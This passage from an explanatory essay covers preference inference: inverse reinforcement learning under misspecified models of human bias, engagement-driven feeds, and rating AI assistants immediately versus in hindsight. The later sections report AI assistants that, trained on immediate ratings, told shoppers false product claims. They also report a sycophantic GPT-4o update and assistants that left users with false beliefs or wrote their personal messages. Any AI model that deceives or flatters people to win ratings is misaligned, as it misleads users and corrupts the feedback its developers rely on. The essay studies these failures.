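The first part of their argument is close to a proof. Running a person's planner on their reward function produces their behaviour, so no account can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The third and fourth accounts of the smoker add a few lines of code to a complete description of his behaviour, so they are about as simple as an account can be. The fifth account is the first with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the rewards, so it is about as simple as the first.

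The second part, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that any account people would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones. Such an account has to state the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that with each other and sometimes with their own earlier opinions.

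One objection to the conjecture is that a very complicated account can still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If the smoker really has goals and plans imperfectly, the shortest program that behaves like him may contain those goals and that imperfect planning. The empty accounts would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the same program plus a few extra lines. The argument also seems to apply equally to physics, where a "law" could just list every event in the history of the universe, yet physicists make good progress by looking for simple laws.

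This objection weakens the claim that simplicity favours the empty accounts, but simplicity is still not a reliable way to find out what the smoker wants. Suppose the sensible account is the shortest and the reversed one is two binary digits longer. The usual way of favouring simplicity halves an account's weight for each extra digit, so the reversed account would have a quarter of the sensible one's weight. That is far too much for a machine that might act on the reversed account. The comparison with physics also fails, because two theories that predict the same events are equally useful for prediction, but two accounts that predict the same purchases can recommend opposite ways of treating the smoker.

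A follow-up post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, develops this difference. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat something as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict what it will do. The post argues that we instead attribute preferences to people so that we can satisfy those preferences. If so, we have no reason to expect the best predictive theory to separate goals from biases in the way a helper needs.

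Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Nearly everybody would accept that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, which rules out the fifth account of the smoker. Ruling out the third and fourth is hardly more controversial. But choosing between the first and second requires a view on whether his plans or his purchases should count, and economists and philosophers have been arguing about that. Shah and colleagues' neural network also relied on assumptions of this kind.

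### When the assumed bias is wrong

Whatever a learner assumes about people's biases will be at least slightly wrong. Suppose Dina's learner assumes a k of 1/4 when the true value is 1. It then gives the next step a weight of 0.8 and the one after a weight of 2/3. Her choices in the gym and her bookings now imply that

x + 0.8y = −1

0.8x + (2/3)y = −0.5

so x = −10 and y = 11.25. The learner concludes that exercise is worth 1.25 to her in the long run and that she fails to do it because of present bias. In fact, she loses 1 each time she exercises. It has the right kind of bias and two good sources of data, but it underestimates how strong the bias is.

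Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even tiny errors like this can make the inferred rewards very wrong. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any set of observations one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose rewards are very far from those the learner infers. The construction is artificial, however, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe.

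Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under one condition, the average error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the gap between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour, so a more accurate model of the person lowers the limit on the error. The condition is that the likelihood of each action depends on the rewards in a smooth, single-peaked way. Roughly, once raising the reward for chocolate starts to make someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. They admit that some simple cases violate this condition.

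They apply the theorem to short-sighted people, for whom the error in the assumed discount factor in turn limits the behavioural gap. But the multiplier grows very large when people are patient. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 per step and the true one is 0.95, with two actions and rewards of at most 1, the formula allows a gap of 320, which rules out almost nothing. These short-sighted people also discount exponentially, so they never reverse a plan.

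Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic theorem. In small grid worlds, simulated people could stop at a nearby reward or take a dangerous route to a larger one, and modest short-sightedness caused only modest errors in the learner's inferences. They also had ten people play a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then tested learners that made different assumptions about how people play, ranging from near-perfect piloting to the behaviour of the imitation. The closer a learner's assumptions were to the imitation, the more accurately it inferred where the player was trying to land.

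In each test, however, the learner had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that unlimited data would identify the rewards, which sets aside the ambiguity between Clara and Dina.

Work that allows a wider range of rewards reaches more pessimistic conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferences go wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wrong discount factor makes a learner's inferences unreliable if its model leaves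 rewards ambiguous up to potential shaping, as most models do. This is because rewards that cancel at one discount rate don't cancel at another, which is also how Clara got her doubles.

These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues. A learner that has to find one number in a known task can tolerate a slightly wrong model of the person, because few alternatives fit the person's behaviour. This is not true of a learner that considers every possible reward function. Someone who builds a shopping service or an assistant therefore has to narrow the possibilities in advance, and will base that choice on what they think people want.

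Chan and colleagues found that learners did badly when they treated a bias as noise. In one of their examples, a simulated person looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid, unaware of another at the top. A learner that assumes the person's mistakes are random infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, although the person never compared them.

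The assumption that people slip at random is also odd. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a person who followed the softmax rule exactly would have to know the value of every action perfectly and still sometimes choose a worse one.

A more modest remedy is to keep the softmax rule but trust some choices less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) rejects the usual practice of using a single λ for all of a person's judgements. Varying λ improved the rewards a system learned from human feedback, even when the system detected biases imperfectly.

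The inference about the smoker depends heavily on the values of λ. Suppose a learner has seen 20 evenings, on 19 of which he bought cigarettes, and three Sunday resolutions not to smoke, which it treats as choices between the same two options. Under the softmax rule, the learner infers that he prefers the option whose choices have the larger total λ. If each resolution has a λ of 1 and each evening a λ of 0.1, the evenings favour smoking by (19 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.8 and the resolutions favour abstaining by 3, so the learner infers that he would rather not smoke. If each evening instead has a λ of 0.2, the evenings favour smoking by 3.6, and the learner infers that he would rather smoke.

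Letting the learner choose whichever values of λ fit best would make matters worse. There are far more purchases than resolutions, so the learner would treat the resolutions as random and the purchases as sincere. The values of λ therefore have to come from another source. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* acknowledges that overriding a person's expressed preference is morally difficult, and defends doing so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

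## Inferring what users endorse from platform data

Social media companies have to guess what their users want, mostly from what those users do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. People choose to reply or linger in the moment, so a system that maximises these actions may increase use while showing people less of what they value.

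*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps in a bowl, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be much more confident that the guest wanted a refill. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company only wants to make its users happy, so any harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour.

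### How longer sessions can be worth less

Suppose a woman watches short videos one after another. Each video takes time that would be worth 1 unit to her if she spent it on something else. While she is interested, a video is worth v on average. After each video, she stays interested with probability q, and once she loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to her.

If she always acted on reflection, she would stop at that point. But each video also has a probability p of appealing to her impulses, in which case she watches the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos while interested, gaining v − 1 from each, and then another p/(1 − p) videos, losing 1 on each. So

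value of a session = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

She knows these averages and opens the app only if a session is worth having. The table shows what happens when v is 2.

| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos watched | Value of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
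| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Either of the first two changes raises her viewing from 5 videos to 8, so the company can't tell from session length which change it made. If it keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, her sessions lengthen until she suddenly gives up the app. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts. They prove that when only p changes, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value.

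Moreish videos aren't always bad for her. Suppose the catchier ones are also more enjoyable, so that v is 2 + p. Her sessions are then worth most, about 6.5 units, when p is 0.55 and she watches about six videos. They are longest, at about 14.5 videos, when p is just over 0.9, but sessions that long are worth nothing to her.

Engagement can also mislead a company about someone with perfect self-control. If a tutorial maker pads out a series so that v falls to 1.3 and q rises to 0.9, a viewer with a p of 0 watches 10 videos instead of 5, but gains 3 units instead of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, the engaging content is either more moreish or, like the padded tutorial, holds people for longer while giving them less per item. Maximising engagement works well where no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

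Kleinberg and colleagues openly side with the patient self in all of this, treating the reflective system's valuation as what the user actually wants.

### What else a company could observe

Many platforms survey their users about satisfaction. In this model, a company could learn p by asking the woman how many videos she had wanted to watch. If she says 5 but watched 8, the gap of 3 equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.75.

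Comparing satisfaction after long and short sessions is riskier. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if q is greater than p, sessions above some length are worth more the longer they last. With a q of 0.8 and a p of 0.75, the formulas imply that her 8-video sessions are worth 1.7 on average and her 20-video sessions 5.2. The longer sessions are worth more because she tends to watch 20 videos on days when she stays interested for longer. Removing the impulsive pull would raise the value of her average session from 2 to 5, but a company that compared only long and short sessions might conclude that long sessions are good for her. To detect the possible improvement, it would have to compare her satisfaction before and after changing the selection of videos.

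Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where engagement is a reliable guide, and relying on engagement data there. They also suggest adding a reminder to take a break to a feed and watching what happens. People who are still interested will carry on, so if many leave at once, the content is probably moreish. Similarly, if autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that such conclusions rest on the designer's intuition about what a feature does to people, which the data alone can't supply.

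### Whether people come back

The woman in this model stops opening the app when it is no longer worth her time, which suggests that visits may be better evidence of value than the length of each visit. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, turn this idea into a method. The researchers, who worked at Meta, assume that a moreish session tempts people back soon afterwards, while a valuable one keeps bringing them back for longer. The rate at which a user visits is then

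base rate + the sum over past sessions of [a × f × e^(−f × t) + b × s × e^(−s × t)]

Here t is the time since a session, and a and b are how many extra visits the session prompts through impulse and through its value. The impulse effect fades at rate f, and the value effect fades at a slower rate, s.

In their simulations, f is 4 and s is 1. If we count time in days and a session prompts 0.4 extra visits through impulse and 0.4 through value, then just after the session impulse adds 1.6 visits a day to her rate and value adds 0.4. The two contribute equally after about eleven hours, and a day after the session impulse adds 0.03 and value 0.15. An algorithm can estimate both sets of tastes for each user by comparing the kinds of content people return to quickly with the kinds they return to later, and then recommend only according to the tastes that reflect value.

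Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data would identify both sets of tastes if users see enough variety, f and s differ, and the choice of what to show doesn't depend on when the user visited before. A feed that adapts to every visit would break the last condition.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. It found the content with the highest value, while recommending according to both sets of tastes together did much worse when the two conflicted even slightly. The method may need a lot of data. One test used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user, which would take someone who opened an app 50 times a day 56 years to produce. They suggest pooling the data of similar users.

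The method fails if impulsive visits persist for as long as valued ones. When f and s were equal in the simulations, the estimates of the two sets of tastes were badly wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also leave long-term addiction out of the model, so a smoker who returns to the same shop every evening for years would appear very satisfied. They reply that other research has found a positive relationship between long-term use and value, so return visits, averaged over many people, should at least be a better guide than clicks to what people value. That seems reasonable for a feed that people abandon when it bores them, but much less so for one they can't stop using.

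*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) proposes that companies observe people for longer, to bring recommendations closer to what users think they should do, and compare new users with experienced ones to detect habits. Observing for longer helps only if habits stop influencing behavior sooner than what users value does.

### How long the habit lasts

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) measured this in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use.

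While the payments lasted, this group spent 56 minutes a day less on these apps than the control group, a reduction of 39%. They still spent 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Past use can therefore affect present use for weeks. If visits follow the same pattern, a method that treats slowly fading effects as a sign of value would count part of this habit as value. The habit may still have had some value, since people may also return because they have learned to use an app well.

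Participants understood that cutting down would make them use the apps less later, and they predicted the size of the effect well. Yet those who knew that payments were coming hardly cut down beforehand, although doing so would have made the money easier to earn. Their response was 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes full account of the habit. People evidently don't always act on what they know about their habits, so even a well-informed user's visits may be little evidence of what she endorses.

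### Limits that people set for themselves

In the same experiment, a separate random draw gave some participants the option of limiting their daily time on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't immediately override it, unlike the limits that Apple and Google build into their phones. Participants earned nothing for setting a limit.

Even so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. The option to set limits reduced average use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the option for three weeks. This demand is much stronger than demand for most other commitment devices.

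The limits took effect a day after people set them, so they are evidence of a long-run preference. The gym members who signed contracts both to go more and to go less are a reason not to trust such choices too readily. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept renewing a familiar choice for weeks, and that those who used limits also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. This is a good reply, but the surveys had guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and Allcott and colleagues expect that just offering the feature would have had less effect. A company therefore couldn't infer that users who don't set limits are happy with how much they use the platform.

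Allcott and colleagues estimated from the combined effects of the payments and the limits that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the direct effect of the limits, because using the apps less today also weakens the habit tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade, though most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger figures.

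*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that discounted everybody's viewing time by a third would misjudge both groups. The brief estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of what individual platforms are worth to their American users start at $50 billion a year, so people may use an app more than they want to and still be much better off for having it.

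The gains in well-being from cutting down were small. Among people paid to use the apps less, an overall well-being index rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better, with no reliable change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The brief also cites a 2025 study in which giving up Facebook or Instagram for five additional weeks improved a similar index by about 0.05. The 2020 participants were not representative of American adults, and feeds have changed since then, especially with the growth of short videos. In March 2026, the decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, but a platform can't use that decision to identify which of its users' minutes were unwanted.

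### Ranking by what people say they want

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. Milli and colleagues asked whether people also preferred the tweets ranked by engagement. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

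Participants rated the algorithm's selection of tweets only slightly higher overall than the newest-first list (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and it left readers feeling worse about that side. Because both lists drew on each person's actual feed, the choice of whom to follow can't fully explain these differences.

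Wanting to see "tweets like it" is a preference about the future, so these answers are closer to a long-run preference than a click is. But they require no sacrifice, like a smoker's statement that he wants to quit. Milli and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that a platform should simply follow people's answers. From about twenty tweets, they picked the ten that each person rated highest. The resulting list was less angry and partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Choosing the less hostile of equally rated tweets greatly reduced this problem, but a platform that did so would be adding its own judgement about what people should see.

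Social media companies rarely have such ratings, and engagement remains the main target for ranking. A trial with 6,488 people suggests that judging systems by clicks alone can favour those that users value less. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built systems that made personalised recommendations in real time, based on either a person's actual preferences or their ideal ones. People clicked somewhat less on recommendations that matched their ideals, but were more likely to feel better off and to think their time well spent. They were also willing to pay more.

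## Rating AI help at once and in hindsight

Developers of AI assistants depend less on clicks than social media companies do, because they can ask people which replies they like. In RLHF, people usually compare two replies to the same request. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which replies people will like, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score highly on this model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also train assistants on examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

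People usually give this feedback at the end of the exchange. They can judge a joke right away, but they haven't yet lived with the result of advice on which television to buy or whether to leave a job.

### Why immediate ratings reward high hopes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the value of advice often depends on what happens after people act on it. A rater who hasn't seen the consequences has to guess them, and the assistant's reply influences the guess. So the assistant can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the rater more optimistic.

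They distinguish two ways of valuing an exchange, both based on the same preferences. The foresight value is the utility a person expects, given what she believes when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts for her, whatever the assistant has led her to believe.

Suppose a woman wants an 8K television, and the shop has none. In Liang and colleagues' scoring, buying nothing scores 0 and buying one without 8K scores −1. Buying a suitable one would score up to 1, depending on whether she paid more than necessary.

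| The assistant's reply | What she does | Value she expects when the chat ends | Value once the television arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: none of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| False: the cheapest one has 8K | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

If she rates the replies at once, she will prefer the false one. Training reinforces whatever raters liked, so it will make such claims more common even if nobody intends any deception. If she waits until the television arrives to rate them, she will prefer the truthful one.

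Liang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small language models to advise shoppers. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction and true value also diverged in advice on restaurants and university courses. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the ratings during training, so these results show the effects of training on simulated customers' ratings.

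### Simulating the outcome first

Developers could wait for real consequences before collecting ratings, but that is slow, and some of the consequences would harm people. Liang and colleagues instead propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as a television arriving with the wrong resolution, and the rater judges the service after seeing this simulated outcome.

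The simulator will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that one time in five it reports that the television has 8K. The false reply then earns an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, compared with 0 for the truthful one. These errors make the false reply look less bad than it is, but the assistant can't make them more frequent by making its claim more convincing, because the simulator doesn't use the conversation. With immediate ratings, a more convincing claim would have earned a higher rating.

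This argument holds only if the simulator is independent of what the assistant said and its errors are fairly small. Liang and colleagues suggest making it independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. In the example, if the simulator were wrong more than half of the time, the false reply would score higher, and the assistant would be rewarded for persuading people to buy televisions that the simulator overrated. An imperfect simulator removes the reward for simply raising hopes, but not every reward for misleading people.

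Training with simulated outcomes raised satisfaction and the true value of the purchases. It also helped a little outside shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of tests the models had not trained on, the average score for avoiding made-up facts was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about the products before deciding whether to buy one. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. They rated the service from 1 to 5. The buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used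 returns as the measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have found no real difference between the chatbots, and might have released the one whose customers mostly regretted their decisions. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings had generally made better decisions, but immediate ratings of the other chatbot had no reliable relationship with the quality of the decision. Immediate ratings are therefore better evidence when the assistant is honest, but whether it is honest is what a developer would be trying to find out.

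The shoppers were not spending their own money, and they had been told what to want. The experiment is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward false claims about things people can check later. It is much weaker evidence about advice on a career or a marriage, where people are often unsure what they want.

### Thumbs up in ordinary use

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. But OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

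Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, studied users' ratings of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They sampled more than 500,000 rated exchanges from late 2024 to late 2025. A language model flagged conversations that could disempower users, which they define as leaving them with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. In a typical example, the assistant writes every message in someone's romance, including the emojis, and says how many hours to wait before sending. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common severe type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

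Users gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general, for all three kinds of potential harm. When a conversation showed that the harm had actually happened, users gave a thumbs up far less often than average if they had acted on the assistant's scripts or adopted its value judgements, but still more often than average if they had adopted a false belief.

The two sets of ratings come from different conversations, so they don't show that people enjoyed the help and later regretted it. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method. An outsider can often tell that a message went against a user's values only because the user comes back and says so, as some did when they wrote "it wasn't me" about messages the assistant had drafted. A user who sent a similar message and was pleased with it would probably not have been counted.

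The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more revealing. In one group of roughly 50 such users, most still held their belief, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. Asking them to rate the help again later would not have given a more informed answer unless they had learned they were wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the model rated highest. These were about as likely to be disempowering as replies chosen at random. Users appeared to like disempowering replies, whereas the model neither favoured nor penalised them.

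They acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Someone may be glad, on reflection, to let an assistant plan their week, so a high rating for a reply that tells the user what to do is not in itself a sign of a lapse in self-control.

Developers' published guidelines now address this problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, warns against serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It accepts reliance on Claude if people would endorse it on reflection. This makes reflective preference the official standard, but a developer still needs a way to find out what a particular user would endorse.

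### Asking again two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with an AI assistant when it ends. If an email on a similar subject arrives later, such as a hotel confirmation after a chat about travel, BITE shows them the conversation and asks them to rate it again.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The table shows how the ratings changed.

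| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

On every measure, most of the changes were unfavourable to the assistant. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not have been if Gebreegziabher and colleagues had corrected for testing five qualities. There were eight people, so one or two disappointed users could account for much of the pattern. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, so we can learn little from the figures about personal advice.

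The interviews help explain why people revised their ratings. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy the assistant had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject. A third said that answering the survey so often had made her notice how eager the assistant was to agree with her, so the survey itself had changed how she judged the assistant's help.

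### Asking about the long run now

Asking people a different question is quicker than waiting for them to rate an answer in hindsight. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask assistants to settle personal matters for them, such as whether they are being unreasonable or should quit a job. The researchers trained models to give less directive answers, which help a person think without deciding for them, and showed 198 people pairs of answers.

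People asked to choose the answer they preferred picked the less directive one 46% of the time. A separate group, asked to choose as if they wanted to develop their own interpretation, picked it 53% of the time. Each person answered only once, so the difference doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The question affected the choice only slightly, and the second group still picked the more directive answer almost half the time.

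A smaller study by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to measuring considered judgement. Fifty-two people donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, 140,834 messages in all, and each was shown a breakdown of how they had used the assistant. Before seeing it, only 12 had correctly named their most common type of use. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. When asked how they wanted an assistant to answer personal questions, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, 24 wanted an even balance and only 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

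These people judged their own behaviour with the record in front of them, which few raters do. But like the smokers who say they want to quit, they gave up nothing by stating their judgment. They may also have had good reasons for what they did. One wrote that she tends to let the AI decide when she is under stress, and prefers to work things out for herself when life calms down. An assistant that followed only her calm answer would withhold direct advice when she most wanted it. Her calm answer may be wiser, or she may have forgotten what the stress was like.

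Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, had the same raters answer both questions. They first had three leading models reply to 1,280 situations that people had posted on Reddit. Between 91% and nearly 100% of the models' replies took the same supportive, reassuring approach, compared with 46% of the human replies that Reddit users had favoured. Kumar and colleagues then trained a small model to vary its approach, challenging some people and giving others practical help.

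A group of 159 experienced advice-givers compared the new model's replies with the original model's, first by what the person asking would want now and then by what would help them in the longer term. The new model won 49.5% of the comparisons on immediate preference and 56.3% on longer-term help, a statistically reliable difference of 6.8 percentage points. But the raters also thought the new model's replies slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the language models Kumar and colleagues used as judges had predicted less harm.

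An earlier version of the model, trained only to copy human replies, lost to the original about three times out of four on both questions, so the two rankings often agree.

Asking raters about the long run shows that they can tell what would please a person from what would help, and it takes no more work than asking about immediate preference. But the raters were predicting how advice would affect strangers, and nobody checked what happened to them. A ranking by longer-term help is still a forecast, so training on it would reward an assistant for sounding as if it would do people good, and a bracing tone might be enough to earn that reward.

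### Learning a fact and changing one's ranking

The shoppers lowered their ratings because they learned that the television lacked 8K. They wanted 8K resolution before and after, so they weren't time-inconsistent.

Suppose a man with a β of 0.7 shows an assistant his job application. A soothing reply would give him 4 units of pleasure now and nothing later. A frank one would cause him 2 units of discomfort now and bring 8 units of benefit later. Even knowing all this, he prefers the soothing reply as he reads them, because it is worth 4 to him and the frank one is worth −2 + 0.7 × 8 = 3.6. A week earlier, when all the effects were still in the future, he would have multiplied everything by 0.7 and preferred the frank reply, by 4.2 to 2.8.

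A developer could ask him in advance what kind of reply he wants, or ask him to rate the replies once the discomfort is over. Hindsight simulation wouldn't help him, since it would only give him information he already has. Asking the television buyer in advance wouldn't help if she then believed a false claim.

The two errors need different remedies, but most studies of delayed ratings mix them. A developer could separate them by varying both when people rate and when they learn the outcome. One group would rate the reply at once, a second would rate it two days later without learning anything new, and a third would rate it at once but after seeing the outcome. If the second group's ratings differed from the first's, some people had probably changed their ranking. A difference between the third group and the first would reflect new facts. None of these studies made this comparison. BITE came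 closest, but its users could look things up between the two ratings, and some did.

### What can go wrong with hindsight

Ratings made long afterwards may favour harsh replies, just as ratings made on the spot favour comforting ones. Suppose the man with the job application could have received a brutal reply that caused him 10 units of distress and brought him 9 units of benefit. It would have left him worse off than no reply at all. But if the distress is over and he counts only what he has gained, he will rate the brutal reply at 9 and the frank one at 8.

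Memory also distorts ratings made in hindsight. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993), people held a hand in painfully cold water for a shorter trial and a longer one. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, because it ended with slightly warmer water. Someone rating a long conversation from memory may likewise give too much weight to how it ended. BITE reduces this problem by showing people the original exchange.

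People also blame advisers for bad luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) found that people rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Training averages over many ratings, so luck should mostly cancel out unless people punish failures more than they reward successes. Suppose bold advice works four times in five. If users rate each success 1 and each failure −1, bold advice averages 0.6 and beats cautious advice that always gets 0.3. If they rate each failure −3 instead, the average falls to 0.2 and the assistant learns to be cautious.

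Users who were badly served may never return to give a second rating. If 64% of an assistant's users regretted its advice, as in the shopping experiment, but were only a quarter as likely as the others to answer a follow-up survey, the developer would see a regret rate of about 31%. In the BITE study, 111 of the 182 conversations never received a second rating, partly because the system needed a matching email to prompt one.

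Delay is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training comparisons for each task. At the rate in the BITE study, about 1,100 people could supply that many follow-up ratings in two weeks. BITE's participants were paid between 40 and 100 dollars each, so the ratings would cost between about 45,000 and 110,000 dollars, which a large developer could easily afford. But a two-day wait, though long enough to check homework, is far too short to find out whether someone should have changed careers. By the time that person knew, the developer would have replaced the model many times.

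Simulating the outcome avoids the wait for it, but this works best when the outcome is a fact that the simulator can look up or guess, like the resolution of a television. To predict whether a woman will be glad she left her job, the simulator needs a model of her preferences, which the ratings were supposed to provide.

### When the assistant has shaped the judge

Hindsight ratings come from the person as they are after using the assistant. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical framework in which an AI system's actions can change what people want as well as the world around them. According to the summary in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), every training method implicitly gives priority to people's preferences at a particular moment. IRL prioritises the preferences they had when the learner observed them, RLHF prioritises the ones they have after the interaction,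 and a feed that maximises engagement prioritises whatever they want right now.

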